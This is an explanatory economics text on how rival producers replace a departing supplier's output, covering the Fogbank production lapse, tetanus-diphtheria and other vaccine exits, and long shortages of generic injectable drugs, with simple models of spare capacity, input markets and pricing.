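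NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's explanation that it had to rebuild a dismantled production capability from scratch, and that the retirements made a difficult job harder. The schedule partly supports this explanation, since the new plant opened about a year late and GAO observed that this matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. Better management might have avoided that delay even with the lost know-how. But NNSA had planned two years of trial production because it needed to relearn the process, and the late opening halved that time.

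Good records can reduce the loss of know-how when a producer closes. The Rocky Flats plant, now closed, made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and its staff documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still uses those records to make better decisions.

### Lead times and spare capacity

Even when every firm knows how to fill the gap and wants to, it lasts at least until firms can raise output. The fastest way is usually to use spare capacity. Expanding an existing plant takes longer, and a newcomer has to build and staff a plant from nothing.

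In a market of 100 units a year where the leader made 40, the routes might look like this:

| Route | Output begins after | Units added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 3 months | 12 |
| Expansion of rivals' plants | 2 years | 15 |
| A newcomer's plant | 4 years | 13 |

R rises from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.68, and reaches 1 after four years. By then buyers have gone without a total of 85 units. Without the spare capacity, they would have gone without 130 and would still be short 12 units a year. A modest amount of spare capacity therefore greatly reduces the loss, because it is available when the shortage is worst.

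Spare capacity costs money to keep, especially if it includes workers whose skills must be maintained. While the Pantex plant in Texas waited for refurbished W76 parts, NNSA spent $24 million in one fiscal year to keep it on standby, partly to maintain the technicians' skills. A company that competes on cost has good reason to avoid such spending unless buyers pay for it.

Extra money does not always shorten the slower routes, because some steps have to follow others. A firm cannot test a production process on equipment it has not installed, or correct a fault before tests reveal it. When the Fogbank batches failed, NNSA made the material a priority across its laboratories and factories ("Code Blue"), but it still missed the September 2007 date. Approvals had already caused part of the delay, because NNSA told the contractor at a late stage to apply stricter nuclear safety rules, which meant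 adding equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather.

Starting production can take years even with existing buildings and good records. After the government decided in 1997 to make pits at Los Alamos on a smaller scale and a later schedule, the laboratory took six years to produce one fit for the stockpile, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the decision itself postponed the work.

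A substitute product can fill the gap sooner if buyers accept it. NNSA considered a cheaper and simpler alternative to Fogbank in 2000 but dropped it because the agency was confident it could make the original again and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. NNSA returned to the alternative only in 2007, when production was already in trouble. An earlier NNSA review had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

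### What happens to the plant, the people and the inputs

The lead time can be close to zero if another producer takes over the departed firm's assets. This depends partly on who values them most. In the hypothetical market, an outsider who bought the leader's plant and ran it would earn about 1,406 per period. One of the rivals would earn 1,600 with the plant but only 56 if the outsider had it, so the rival would pay up to 1,544. The rival therefore outbids the outsider and runs the plant, so total output falls only slightly, as after a merger.

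A less efficient plant might close instead. If the departed firm's unit cost was 40, the same as its rivals', an outsider could earn 225 per period by running its plant. That would cut each rival's profit from 400 to 225, so the two rivals together would pay up to 350 per period to keep the plant shut. Neither rival would outbid the outsider on its own, because each gains only 175 from the closure, and a joint purchase could break competition law.

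People can move more easily than plants, and some of their knowledge moves with them, but it may be worth less in a new place. A manager who had worked at Rocky Flats until it closed in 2005 later joined the leadership of Los Alamos and described his experience of making pits as "key", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Benkard's data suggest, however, that experience transfers only in part. Lockheed made a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants as the standard one, yet only about 70 percent of the production experience carried over. Benkard regards this as an upper bound on what would carry over between two different aircraft, so a rival that hires the departed firm's workers probably gains less than they contributed before, and it gains nothing if they retire or move to other industries.

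When producers share an input in fixed supply, the leader's exit can make replacement easier because it frees the input its rivals need to expand. Suppose that all producers depend on a mineral of which only 100 tonnes a year are available, and that the leader uses 40 tonnes to make 40 units. Its rivals cannot expand while it is operating. When it leaves, its 40 tonnes go on sale, the mineral becomes cheaper and the rivals buy it. Judging the rivals by their ability to expand before the exit would therefore underestimate R.

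For a small exit, the share of the released input that others take up is roughly

e / (e + s)

where e measures how strongly the other producers' purchases respond to its price, and s how strongly the input's suppliers do. If supply is fixed, s is zero and the others take everything. If the two responses are equally strong, the others take half, and suppliers produce less of the input to account for the rest.

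Rivals must also be able to use the input they buy. If they need 1.25 tonnes per unit, the leader's 40 tonnes make only 32 units and R is 0.8. If their plants can process only 25 more tonnes, they add 20 units and R is 0.5. Some of the input may also go to another industry that will pay more for it. And if the leader keeps its 40 tonnes a year under contract and leaves them unused, nobody can use them to replace its output. Likewise, rivals can use the computing capacity an AI developer has under contract only if the developer releases it.

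### When the price cannot rise

In all the models so far, the price rises after an exit and makes extra output worthwhile. Contracts or regulations can prevent that rise. Suppose the leader's exit removes 40 units. Rivals could make 10 more units on their existing lines at a cost of 45 each, and another 30 at 58 each by running night shifts and old machines. If contracts hold the price at 50, rivals add only the first 10 units, so R is 0.25 and some buyers go without. At a price above 58, rivals could profitably add all 40, if buyers still wanted them at that price. Low contract prices are one suspected reason why shortages of some generic drugs last so long.

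A long contract can also have the opposite effect. The firm that was deciding whether to build a plant preferred to wait when the price was 55 and uncertain. If a buyer guaranteed it 55 for the life of the plant, it would build at once, because its average cost is only 50 and it would learn nothing useful by waiting. For this to work, the guaranteed price must cover the full cost of new output, and the guarantee must last long enough to repay the plant.

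When a government is the only buyer, replacement production depends on its budget rather than on a market price. NNSA used its Fogbank pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 to relearn the process, but then had no money to continue because it had moved funds to other weapons it considered more urgent. In 2004, expecting the main plant to open late, it paid for more work at the pilot plant. That work showed that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality, but NNSA did not finish all the work it had planned before production began.

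## What happened when vaccine makers left the market?

Vaccine production has several of the obstacles just described. A batch can take a year to make, the regulator must approve each batch before sale, and most vaccines have only one or two makers. In January 2001 one of the two main US suppliers of tetanus and diphtheria boosters stopped making them. Supply took 17 months to recover enough for routine use.

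### The tetanus and diphtheria booster

Americans should get the tetanus-diphtheria (Td) booster in early adolescence and then every ten years. In 2000, Aventis Pasteur and Wyeth sold it nationwide. Wyeth told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that it supplied about a quarter of all doses (*Childhood Vaccines*, 2002). The University of Massachusetts made about another 500,000 doses a year, mainly for its own state.

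On 10 January 2001 Wyeth announced that it had stopped making all products containing tetanus toxoid, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in its *Update on the Supply of Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids* (2001). Aventis was the only other national supplier, but a Wyeth spokesman later told a reporter for the Pew Charitable Trusts that the company had expected no harm because enough other makers remained.

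Aventis increased production, but a batch of Td takes about 11 months to make. One manufacturer told GAO that it needed 7 to 8 months to produce the purified vaccine, 8 to 10 weeks to test it, and 4 to 6 weeks for filling, packaging and final approvals. Even a batch started on the day of Wyeth's announcement would not have been ready until December.

Until then, doctors had to ration the available vaccine. In May, the CDC asked them to delay all routine boosters for adolescents and adults until 2002 (*Deferral of Routine Booster Doses of Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids*, 2001). They were to reserve the vaccine for people with wounds, travellers to countries with diphtheria, people who had had fewer than three doses, and pregnant women who had gone ten years without one. About half the states suspended their school immunization laws, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Financing Vaccines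 in the 21st Century* (2003). An FDA official told Meadows (2002) that no outbreaks followed.

The Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the price rose from $1.45 a dose in 1998 to between $6.22 and $7.61 by mid-2001. Aventis said it had to modernise its plants and could not justify continuing at the old price. California usually bought about 210,000 doses a year but got only 70,025 for late 2000 and early 2001, according to California Healthline's *Tetanus/Diptheria Vaccine Shortage Causes Immunization Program Cuts*. At first the higher price could affect only who got the vaccine, because paying more would not have shortened the 11 months needed to make it.

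In June 2002 CDC's *Resumption of Routine Schedule for Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids* told doctors to restart routine boosters and call back the patients they had turned away. Aventis had forecast that there would be enough vaccine by early 2002. CDC had correctly forecast in March 2001 that the shortage would last 12 to 18 months.

### How much of Wyeth's output did others replace?

CDC published no yearly dose counts in these notices, but they give a rough picture:

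| Period | Td distributed (usual level = 100) | Wyeth's production |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, up to November | about 50 | fewer batches released |
| 2001–2002 shortage | about 60 | stopped |
| From June 2002 | enough for routine boosters | stopped |

If Wyeth usually supplied 25 of every 100 doses, the other makers supplied 75. During the shortage they supplied about 60. This gives a replacement rate, R, of −0.6, as if they had responded to Wyeth's exit by making less.

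The more likely reason is that the shortage began before Wyeth left. CDC's *Shortage of Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids* (2000) reported that Wyeth was releasing fewer batches and that maintenance at Aventis had taken longer than planned, which ran down its stocks. If we compared the shortage years with 2000 instead, we would conclude that output rose by a fifth after Wyeth left.

R therefore depends on how much the other producers would have supplied if Wyeth had stayed. If they would have returned to 75 at once, R is −0.6. If their own problems would have held them to 60, R is 0, and if those problems would have held them to 50, R is 0.4. Wyeth's figure of a quarter may also understate its usual share, if it refers to a time when the company was already releasing less. With a usual share of 40 percent, R would be 0 even if the others would have supplied their normal amount.

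Because of the production cycle, Aventis could bring out almost no extra vaccine before December 2001, although the University of Massachusetts had agreed to make another million doses. R was therefore probably close to zero for most of 2001. By June 2002 it was probably close to 1, though the higher price may have reduced demand and made the recovery in supply look more complete than it was. In May 2002, Henry Schein's *Eight Million Doses of Tetanus and Diphtheria Vaccine* still predicted shortages and estimated that 7 to 10 million people had gone without the vaccine in the previous year, but the distributor was also announcing that it had doses to sell.

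It is also unclear how much Td Wyeth would have made if it had stayed. In October 2000 it had agreed with the government to bring two of its facilities up to FDA standards, and it told GAO that it would have needed several years to make compliant Td. Its decision to leave may therefore have reduced output only slightly in 2001 and 2002. The case is better evidence of how slowly other producers replace lost vaccine than of what would have happened if Wyeth had stayed.

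### DTaP lost two makers and kept two

Wyeth's announcement also ended its production of DTaP, the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Wyeth had supplied 25 to 30 percent of US doses. A smaller maker, by then owned by Baxter, had stopped the year before, so only Aventis and GlaxoSmithKline remained.

The DTaP shortage ran from January 2001 to June 2002, ending in the same month as the Td shortage even though the exit left two rivals instead of one. Even then, there was not enough vaccine for large campaigns to catch up on missed doses. The DTaP shortage seems to have been milder, however. CDC asked doctors to defer the fourth of a child's five doses, and the fifth if necessary, but to keep giving the first three. The Institute of Medicine ranked the Td shortage, with shipments down 40 percent, among the most severe of the period, but not the DTaP shortage.

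In 1999 US health authorities asked makers to remove thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from childhood vaccines. To do so, Aventis, one of the two rivals, had to switch from multidose vials to single-dose vials, which use more vaccine per dose. It told GAO that this cut its output by 25 percent. The same request hastened Wyeth's exit, because Wyeth could not fully remove thimerosal from its version. Rivals can't be relied on to replace a departing maker's output if whatever drives out that maker also limits their own production.

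Later, in the winter of 2002, Wyeth paused production of its Hib vaccine, which protects children against a form of meningitis. It had about 30 percent of that market too, and again two rivals remained. But Wyeth stopped because its vial supplier had gone out of business, which didn't affect the other makers. Both raised production to fill the gap, according to Pink Sheet's *Wyeth Hib vaccine shortage*.

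A new product also helped the DTaP supply recover. Pink Sheet (2002) reported that the FDA licensed Daptacel, a second Aventis version, in May 2002, and that Aventis expected to fill all public-sector orders by the third quarter. This was partly good timing, because clinical trials and FDA review together generally take more than five years, and a company that began developing a vaccine when Wyeth left would have finished much too late. The health department told GAO that new vaccines would seldom arrive in time to relieve a shortage.

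### Influenza vaccine and the loss of Chiron

Influenza vaccine supply held up much better after the first two exits. Four companies made 77.9 million doses for the United States in 1999, according to Danzon, Pereira and Tejwani (2005), in *Vaccine Supply*. One of them, Parkedale, left in 2000 after the FDA ordered it to halt production, and wrote off about $45 million rather than pay for upgrades. The other three produced a record of about 87 million doses for the 2001–2002 season. Wyeth announced its exit from the influenza market in November 2002, but manufacturers still distributed 83 million doses in 2003.

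Demand was growing, so these totals do not give R, but they show that the remaining makers could expand. Chiron's plant in Liverpool, which the company acquired in early 2003, raised its output from 25.6 million doses in 2002 to 35.6 million in 2003. Aventis had already invested in 20 percent more capacity in 2001, and pledged another $80 million soon after Wyeth's announcement. The timing of Wyeth's exit probably helped too. Makers produce a new influenza vaccine every year to match the strains in circulation, and US officials choose those strains in February and March, so Wyeth's rivals had several months to revise their plans before making the next season's vaccine.

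In 2004, British regulators shut down Chiron's flu vaccine plant over contamination a few weeks before the season began. Chiron had planned to make 46 to 48 million doses, more than half of what all makers had distributed the year before. Nobody could replace those doses in time, because growing the virus in eggs takes months and makers must deliver by early November.

MedImmune, which made a nasal spray vaccine, could produce 20 million doses a year but planned only 2 million. The unused capacity of 18 million doses equalled about 38 percent of Chiron's planned output, but MedImmune could not use it at short notice because it too grew its virus in eggs. The spray was also only for healthy people aged 5 to 50, not those most at risk.

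British regulators lifted Chiron's suspension in 2005, but for the 2004 season it had the same effect as an exit, because a seasonal vaccine is useless if it arrives a few months late. Earlier exits by other makers may have contributed to the contamination. Danzon and colleagues cite a suggestion that Chiron's rapid expansion in an ageing factory helped cause it. If so, expanding to replace the makers who had left made the remaining supply less reliable.

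### Two later exits

BCG is a tuberculosis vaccine that doctors also use to treat bladder cancer. Mould halted production at Sanofi's Toronto plant in 2012, and in 2017 Sanofi stopped making its bladder cancer version, which left Merck as the only US supplier. In 2020, about three years after Sanofi's exit, Merck announced a new plant in North Carolina and said it would take five to six years to build and get approved. On that schedule, the new capacity would arrive in 2025 or 2026, eight or nine years after Sanofi's exit.

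Another Td maker, MassBiologics, stopped production in 2024. It was the University of Massachusetts producer that had helped in 2001. According to HealthDay's *Tetanus Vaccine May Be in Short Supply After Company Stops Production* (2024), the vaccine's distributor expected stocks to last until June. Sanofi, which by then owned the former Aventis business, planned to make more Td, but CDC still expected supply to be tight that year.

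This time patients had an alternative in Tdap, which also protects against whooping cough. Two makers were supplying it without constraints, and CDC advised doctors to use it where possible. MassBiologics said it left because of falling demand for Td. An exit like this can reduce the output of Td without reducing the number of people protected against tetanus.

### Why so few makers remained

Twenty-six manufacturers held US vaccine licences in 1967. By 2002 only 12 did, and five of the eight routine childhood vaccines had a single maker. Danzon and colleagues attribute this mainly to high fixed costs combined with a small market and buyers who respond strongly to price.

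The Institute of Medicine estimates that fixed costs, such as quality control and depreciation, make up 60 percent of vaccine production costs. Another 25 percent are costs per batch, such as test animals, and only 15 percent vary with the number of doses, such as vials and labels. Suppose a dose costs $10 on average. Once a company has made a batch, each additional dose it sells costs only $1.50. Since vaccines don't keep for long, the company gains by selling at any price above that. Two makers of the same vaccine can therefore push the price so far below $10 that neither covers its full costs. Danzon and colleagues expect all but one of them to leave eventually, and no newcomer to enter without a better product.

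In Bertrand's model of price competition, total output held up after the leader left if two equally efficient rivals remained. Vaccine makers' costs make it hard for a second rival to stay in business until the leader leaves.

Regulation adds to the fixed costs. Before the FDA licenses a vaccine, the company must build full-scale production capacity, which often costs more than $30 million. The Institute of Medicine suggests that this leads companies to build little more capacity than they expect to use. The FDA also approves every batch, under rules that make it hard for companies to cut costs by improving the production process.

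Lawsuits drove some makers out of the market in the 1980s, when three of the four producers of whooping cough vaccine left. Congress set up a no-fault compensation programme in 1986, which reduced makers' liability risk. They still faced suits over thimerosal in 2002, but a federal advisory group told GAO that liability did not appear to have caused the shortages of 2000 to 2002.

Government involvement could either drive vaccine makers out or encourage them to stay. The government buys about half of all childhood vaccines at a discount, and before 1993 the CDC bought only from the lowest bidder. But official recommendations increase sales and make them more predictable. Makers left the influenza market even though public buyers took less than 20 percent of doses.

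Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, tested these explanations on 241 US vaccine licences from 1901 to 2003, 179 of which had ended. Other things equal, a product with no competitor was over 50 percent less likely to disappear in a given year than one with competitors. They found that CDC's purchases, the price it paid and its price cap had no significant effect on exits. The working paper was not peer reviewed, and many licences ended because a better vaccine had replaced the old one, which need not reduce output. Still, the result suggests that a sole maker is less likely to leave than one of several, even though its exit would do more damage.

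### Low prices or too few makers?

A common alternative explanation is that vaccines run short because they are too cheap to be worth making. Since 1993 federal law has limited price increases on some older vaccines under CDC contracts to the rate of inflation. If low prices caused the shortages, the cheapest vaccines should have been the ones to run short. GAO and the Institute of Medicine give enough detail to check:

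| Vaccine | Major makers in 2002 | Price under CDC contracts | Short in 2001–2002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hib | 3 | below its cap | no |
| Hepatitis B | 2 | no cap | no |
| DTaP | 2 | no cap | yes |
| Polio | 1 | below its cap | no |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 1 | at its cap | yes |
| Td | 1 | makers refused to sell at the cap | yes |
| Chickenpox | 1 | no cap; $32.70 at launch | yes |
| Pneumococcal | 1 | no cap; $43.50 at launch | yes |

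Hib and polio vaccines both sold below the legal maximum price, and neither ran short, but the two newest and most expensive vaccines did. Four of the five vaccines with a single maker ran short, compared with one of the three with more than one. This comparison is rough, because Td had a single maker only after Wyeth left, and the measles and chickenpox shortages both resulted from shutdowns at Merck. The Institute of Medicine also found no apparent short-term link between prices and shortages, but cautioned that profit margins would be a better measure than prices.

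Td provides the strongest support for the price explanation. No maker would sell it to the CDC at the capped price, and Aventis said it could not have continued without charging more. Danzon and colleagues likewise report that influenza vaccine makers facing low prices and volatile demand chose to leave rather than pay for upgrades. Low prices can therefore lead companies to leave or delay investment. But the price of Td had more than quadrupled by mid-2001, and the shortage still lasted another year. By then a higher price could do little to speed recovery, since the only large maker left had to wait for its next batches.

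## Why do shortages of generic injectable drugs outlast the exits that cause them?

The shortage of tetanus-diphtheria boosters ended 17 months after Wyeth left the market. Shortages of generic injectable drugs can last much longer. These drugs are off-patent medicines that hospitals give by needle or drip, such as anaesthetics, antibiotics and many cancer drugs.

In June 2026 the US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, reported that 75 drugs were in shortage in the United States at the end of 2025. Sterile injectables made up 71 percent of them. The average shortage had lasted 5.3 years, up from about two years in 2019, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. Companies discontinued 170 drug products in 2025, 60 percent more than the year before.

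The 5.3-year figure is the average age of ongoing shortages, and a typical shortage is shorter. If ten shortages begin every year, and nine last one year while one lasts ten, the list at any time holds nine short shortages and ten long ones. Their average age is 2.9 years, even though nine in ten shortages end within a year. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2025) found that 72 percent of the shortages that ended in 2021 had lasted less than two years.

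The average length of current shortages also rises when few new ones begin. USP (2025) counted 34 new shortages in 2023 and 11 in 2024, and only four of the 75 on the latest list began in 2025, according to Chain Drug Review's *USP Annual Drug Shortages Report finds rising discontinuations, hidden upstream risk*. The other 71 were each a year older, and the average rose by a year, from 4.3 to 5.3. Still, many shortages do last a long time, as 39 percent of the drugs had been short for more than five years.

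Most disruptions cause no shortage. Manufacturers told the FDA of 1,424 potential shortages in 2025, and the agency counted 330 shortages that it had helped prevent (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). Other producers can evidently fill many gaps, but for some drugs they fail to do so for years.

### Why rivals cannot quickly add a drug

An injected drug does not pass through the gut, so it has to be sterile. Companies make it in clean rooms, and bacteria or mould on a production line can stop work until the company removes them. Galdin (2024), in *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, notes that making injectable drugs leaves much less room for error than making tablets, and that converting an existing factory to make antibiotics or cancer drugs can take years.

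Before a company can sell a generic drug, it must show the FDA that its version is equivalent to the original and that its manufacturing process meets the agency's standards. The application costs between $1 million and $5 million. The company also needs approval if it later wants to use another factory or ingredient supplier. The FDA can speed up these reviews during a shortage.

Some companies hold licences they don't use. Galdin reports that only 39 percent of approved generics were on the market in 2019. A company with an unused licence can skip the first application, but it still needs a working production line and a supply of the active ingredient.

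A single factory often makes many drugs. Ben Venue, a company in Ohio, had permission to make more than 100 at a site with four plants. Many injectables probably sell too little to keep a plant busy on their own, and sharing a plant spreads the cost of clean rooms, inspections and staff. But one closure can then cut off many drugs. A rival whose production lines are full also has to make less of one drug to make more of another, and Galdin notes that switching a line from its assigned product is expensive.

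*The Role of Government Reimbursement in Drug Shortages* (Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley, 2012) found that only three or four of seven large companies make a typical generic injectable. If one stops, the shortage may persist because the others would not profit from making more, lack a licence to do so, or have lost the same ingredient supplier.

### Ben Venue's licences and plants went to different companies

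Ben Venue, one of those seven companies, sold generics through its Bedford Laboratories business and made drugs for other firms. In 2011 it suspended production after recalls and quality problems. It then signed a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement with the FDA, which allowed it to keep making more than 100 essential drugs while it repaired the site, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

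Ben Venue's German owner, Boehringer Ingelheim, spent over $350 million on repairs, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ben Venue site has no place in injectables network* (2014). In October 2013 Ben Venue announced that it would close because it expected to lose about $700 million more over five years. It had about 1,100 employees, according to PharmTech (2013). Erin Fox, who had tracked US drug shortages since 2001, called the closure "a big step back" for the supply of cancer drugs in an interview reproduced in Drug Shortage Report's *Major setback in US cancer drug shortage* (2013).

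Much of Ben Venue's output had probably disappeared before it announced the closure. Citeline's *Hikma to buy Ben Venue's Bedford Labs for up to $300m* reports that the Bedford assets brought in only $19 million in 2013. Comparing output just before and just after the announcement would therefore understate the loss. The announcement mattered mainly because it made permanent a stoppage that Ben Venue had been trying to end.

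Ben Venue Laboratories (2014) announced the sale of the Bedford assets to Hikma, a Jordanian company, in May 2014. Hikma acquired 84 products, according to *Hikma Acquires Ben Venue Generic Injectables Manufacturing Facility In Ohio* (Root, 2014). It paid $225 million up front, nearly 12 times the assets' 2013 revenue, so it must have expected far higher sales once it could make the products.

Hikma also acquired the Ohio plants but left them idle. It planned to make the cancer drugs in Germany and add capacity in Portugal. Hikma expected only limited revenue from the products for two years (Citeline's *Hikma To Buy Bedford, Transfer Manufacturing For U.S. Generics Injectables*). In November 2015 it sold the plants to Xellia (Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Xellia Pharma Acquires Manufacturing Plant*, 2015) but kept the research building, which was being used to help move the Bedford products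 to other factories (CPHI Online's *Hikma announces sale of Ben Venue manufacturing facilities to Xellia Pharmaceuticals*). Hikma separately bought another 49 of Ben Venue's generic drug applications (Jones Day's *Boehringer Ingelheim sells U.S. injectable generics business and ANDAs to Hikma Pharmaceuticals*, 2015).

The four plants were still making nothing two years after the closure was announced. Hikma used the licences but not the plants, so it could restore each drug only once it had moved production to a new factory.

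### Cisplatin and the drug that doctors used instead

Cisplatin and carboplatin are widely used chemotherapy drugs. In early 2023, five manufacturers supplied each drug to the United States, but one, the Indian company Intas, made most of the cisplatin. After an FDA inspection found quality problems, Intas closed its factory to fix them, and cisplatin went into shortage.

If Intas had made half of the cisplatin, the other four producers would have had to double their output to replace its share. Cournot's model predicts a replacement rate, R, of 0.8 when one of five equal firms exits and the others are free to expand. Reaching that rate after the exit of a firm with half the market would still require the others to grow by 80 percent.

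Doctors switched patients to carboplatin, which Intas had also made. The remaining makers couldn't meet the demand, and carboplatin went into shortage later in the year. In a survey of US cancer centres in May 2023, 70 percent were short of cisplatin and 93 percent were short of carboplatin. GAO reports that 16 percent said the carboplatin shortage had delayed treatment.

The FDA worked with the five cisplatin makers to raise output. A sixth company started making the drug again, and a seventh temporarily imported it. The cisplatin shortage ended in June 2024. It had helped cause a shortage of the substitute, carboplatin, which was still short in December 2024 even though two more companies had begun to supply it.

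### Baxter's plant in North Carolina

In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's North Cove plant in North Carolina, which made intravenous (IV) fluids. Baxter supplied roughly 60 percent of US IV fluids, according to PharmaCompass' *US drug shortages reduce 16% YoY in Q1 2025*, though the plant's share may have been smaller. If the plant had made all of Baxter's US supply, other companies would have had to increase their output by 150 percent to replace it.

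Temporarily losing a plant is a poor guide to what would happen if its owner left the market. Some of the emergency supply came from Baxter's own factories abroad, after the FDA had checked them and helped arrange temporary imports. Those factories would not have helped if Baxter had left the US market. Baxter also planned to reopen its closed plant, so rivals had less reason to build new ones.

The storm also affected drugs that were already scarce. NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards, reported that the plant made three injectables on the shortage list. As of January 2025, pharmacists attributed 9 percent of shortages to the hurricane.

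Repeated disruptions can prolong a shortage, as happened with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Ready-mixed bags of heparin ran short in 2017 after a hurricane hit factories in Puerto Rico. Supply had nearly recovered by 2020, when COVID-19 increased demand. In 2023 a tornado hit a warehouse where the bags were stored, and heparin was still in shortage in December 2024. With more spare capacity, supply might have recovered before the next disruption.

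### Why companies don't keep spare capacity

Most US hospitals buy drugs through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many hospitals at once. Buyers treat all approved versions of a generic drug as interchangeable and cannot easily see how reliable each factory is, so they usually choose the cheapest. Janet Woodcock, a former FDA commissioner, and the economist Marta Wosinska argued in 2013 that this discourages spending on quality. As Galdin summarises their argument, companies get no reward for better manufacturing, compete harder on price, and have quality problems often enough to cause shortages.

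A hypothetical company sells 10 million vials a year. Each year it has a 10 percent chance of a breakdown that would cost it $2 million in profit and cost hospitals and patients another $10 million. A backup line would prevent these losses, but it costs $400,000 a year. The line would save everyone combined an average of $1.2 million a year, but only $200,000 of that would go to the company, so the company does without it. Hospitals could make the line worthwhile for the company by paying 2 cents more per vial, but they have no reason to pay more if they can't tell which companies have a backup line.

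Companies usually pay little when they fail to deliver, because their contracts with buyers rarely include strong penalties. If they make too much of a drug, however, they may be unable to sell the surplus at any price. Companies that expand after a rival leaves therefore risk having too much capacity when the shortage ends.

Purchasing contracts also slow price rises because they usually fix prices for one or two years. Most price adjustments take at least three or four quarters. The FDA found lasting price increases for only 18 percent of the drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017.

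The cheapest injectables run short most often. In 2025, generic injectables in shortage averaged $20 a unit, compared with $169 for those not in shortage. Premier, a large purchasing organisation, reported in 2022 that 42 percent of its drugs costing $3 or less per vial were in shortage, but only 6 percent of those costing more than $10. Duke-Margolis' *Framework to Address Chronic Drug Supply Chain Shortages* (2026) attributes shortages to payment systems that put low costs ahead of reliable supply. These comparisons do not prove that low prices cause shortages, since cheap drugs also tend to be older and may come from older factories.

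### What happened when Medicare paid less?

Yurukoglu and colleagues used a change in US health policy to test the price explanation. In their model, each company i chooses its capacity, kᵢ, before it knows whether something will go wrong. An unpredictable factor, εᵢ, then determines how much of that capacity it can use. There are M patients, each of whom needs one unit and would pay up to p_max. The price is

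p_max if the sum of kᵢ × εᵢ is less than M, and 0 otherwise

Companies earn money only during shortages, so they never build enough capacity to eliminate them. If each unit of capacity costs 10 a year and the price during shortages, p_max, is 100, they stop building when they expect a shortage in about one year out of ten. If a contract capped that price at 20, they would stop when they expected a shortage in about one year out of two.

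Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, used to weaken this effect. It paid doctors for injectables according to list prices, which could be far above what doctors paid. One chemotherapy drug with a list price of $740 sold for $7.50. In the model, manufacturers receive part of the difference even when there is no shortage, which makes spare capacity more worthwhile. In 2005 Medicare switched to paying the average selling price from two quarters earlier plus 6 percent, and payments for the median generic injectable fell by about half.

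The study followed 256 injectable drugs from 2001 to 2012. If lower payments caused shortages, drugs that earned more of their revenue from Medicare should have had a larger increase after 2005. Leaving out a term for patents, the equation was

shortage days per year = drug effect + year effect + β × (1 from 2005, 0 before) × log(Medicare share)

The main estimates of β were 5.7 and 6.6. If one drug had twice the Medicare share of another, its annual shortage days therefore rose by about 4 to 4.5 more. In a placebo test that dated the policy change to 2003, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant, which suggests that shortages of these drugs had not already been following different trends.

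In a peer-reviewed 2017 study, Yurukoglu and colleagues also estimated that a 10 percent cut in payments led to 2.8 more shortage days a year. By that estimate, halving the payment would add about 18 days. Off-patent drugs averaged 79 shortage days a year over the whole period, so the cut could account for a noticeable part of the shortages but not most of them.

Galdin doubts that the Medicare change was the main cause. Price competition was already intense before 2005, and shortages also rose in Europe, which had no such change. These facts don't rule out an effect in the United States, because the study compared drugs that depended on Medicare to different degrees.

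### Did moving production abroad make supply less reliable?

Galdin studied whether shortages became more common when production moved abroad. FDA records list factories but not which drugs each one makes, so Galdin combined them with customs records to trace the production of 1,220 injectables from 2004 to 2019. In one comparison, drugs whose production moved abroad were about 12 percent more likely to go into shortage than similar drugs still made in the United States.

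The drugs that companies moved to Asia may already have been the most likely to run short, so Galdin used differences in disease patterns to predict which drugs Asian factories would start making as their home markets grew. Galdin estimated that moving all production to Asia made shortages 54 percent more likely and 130 days longer on average. Both estimates are reliable only if disease patterns affect US shortages solely through where companies make the drugs.

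Galdin also built a model of how buyers choose suppliers. Buyers responded strongly to price, but a supplier's history of shortages had no statistically significant effect on their choices. The model then simulated three policies:

| Policy | Estimated gain for consumers |
|---|---|
| Penalties for failing to supply | 30 to 37% |
| Prices that rise during shortages | 2 to 9% |
| Subsidies for US production | 1 to 2% |

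Penalties reduce shortages most because they give companies a reason to prevent breakdowns. In the earlier example, a penalty of more than $2 million per breakdown would make the backup line worth buying. Higher prices after a disruption help less because companies cannot add much capacity quickly. Subsidies make shortages less frequent but larger, partly because spare stock costs more to produce in the United States. Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile*, adapted from Senate testimony in October 2025, also warns that moving production back indiscriminately can backfire. The findings on penalties, prices and subsidies come from a model, and no one has tested the penalties across the whole market.

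### Why tablets rarely run short

Tablets and capsules can be very cheap too, and companies often stop making them. Of the tablets and other solid oral drugs that companies discontinued in 2025, 65 percent cost less than $1 a unit. If low prices were enough to cause long shortages, these drugs should be short at least as often as injectables. USP's percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

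| | Discontinued in 2025 | New shortages in 2025 | In shortage at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets and other oral solids | 94 | 0 | 12 |
| Injectables | 49 | 2 | 53 |
| Other forms | 27 | 2 | 10 |

Companies discontinued almost twice as many oral drugs as injectables, yet no new oral drug shortage began that year. Low prices may therefore be a better explanation for why companies leave than for why others fail to replace them. Tablet factories do not need sterile lines, so the remaining producers can probably expand more easily.

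The comparison has limits. Even among injectables, there were far more discontinuations than new shortages, and some shortages may appear only after stocks run out. Companies may also discontinue products that few people buy or that many other companies make. USP's *Drug Shortages* reports 100 discontinuations in 2022, 140 in 2023, 106 in 2024 and 170 in 2025, so the 60 percent rise in 2025 partly reflects a low figure for 2024.

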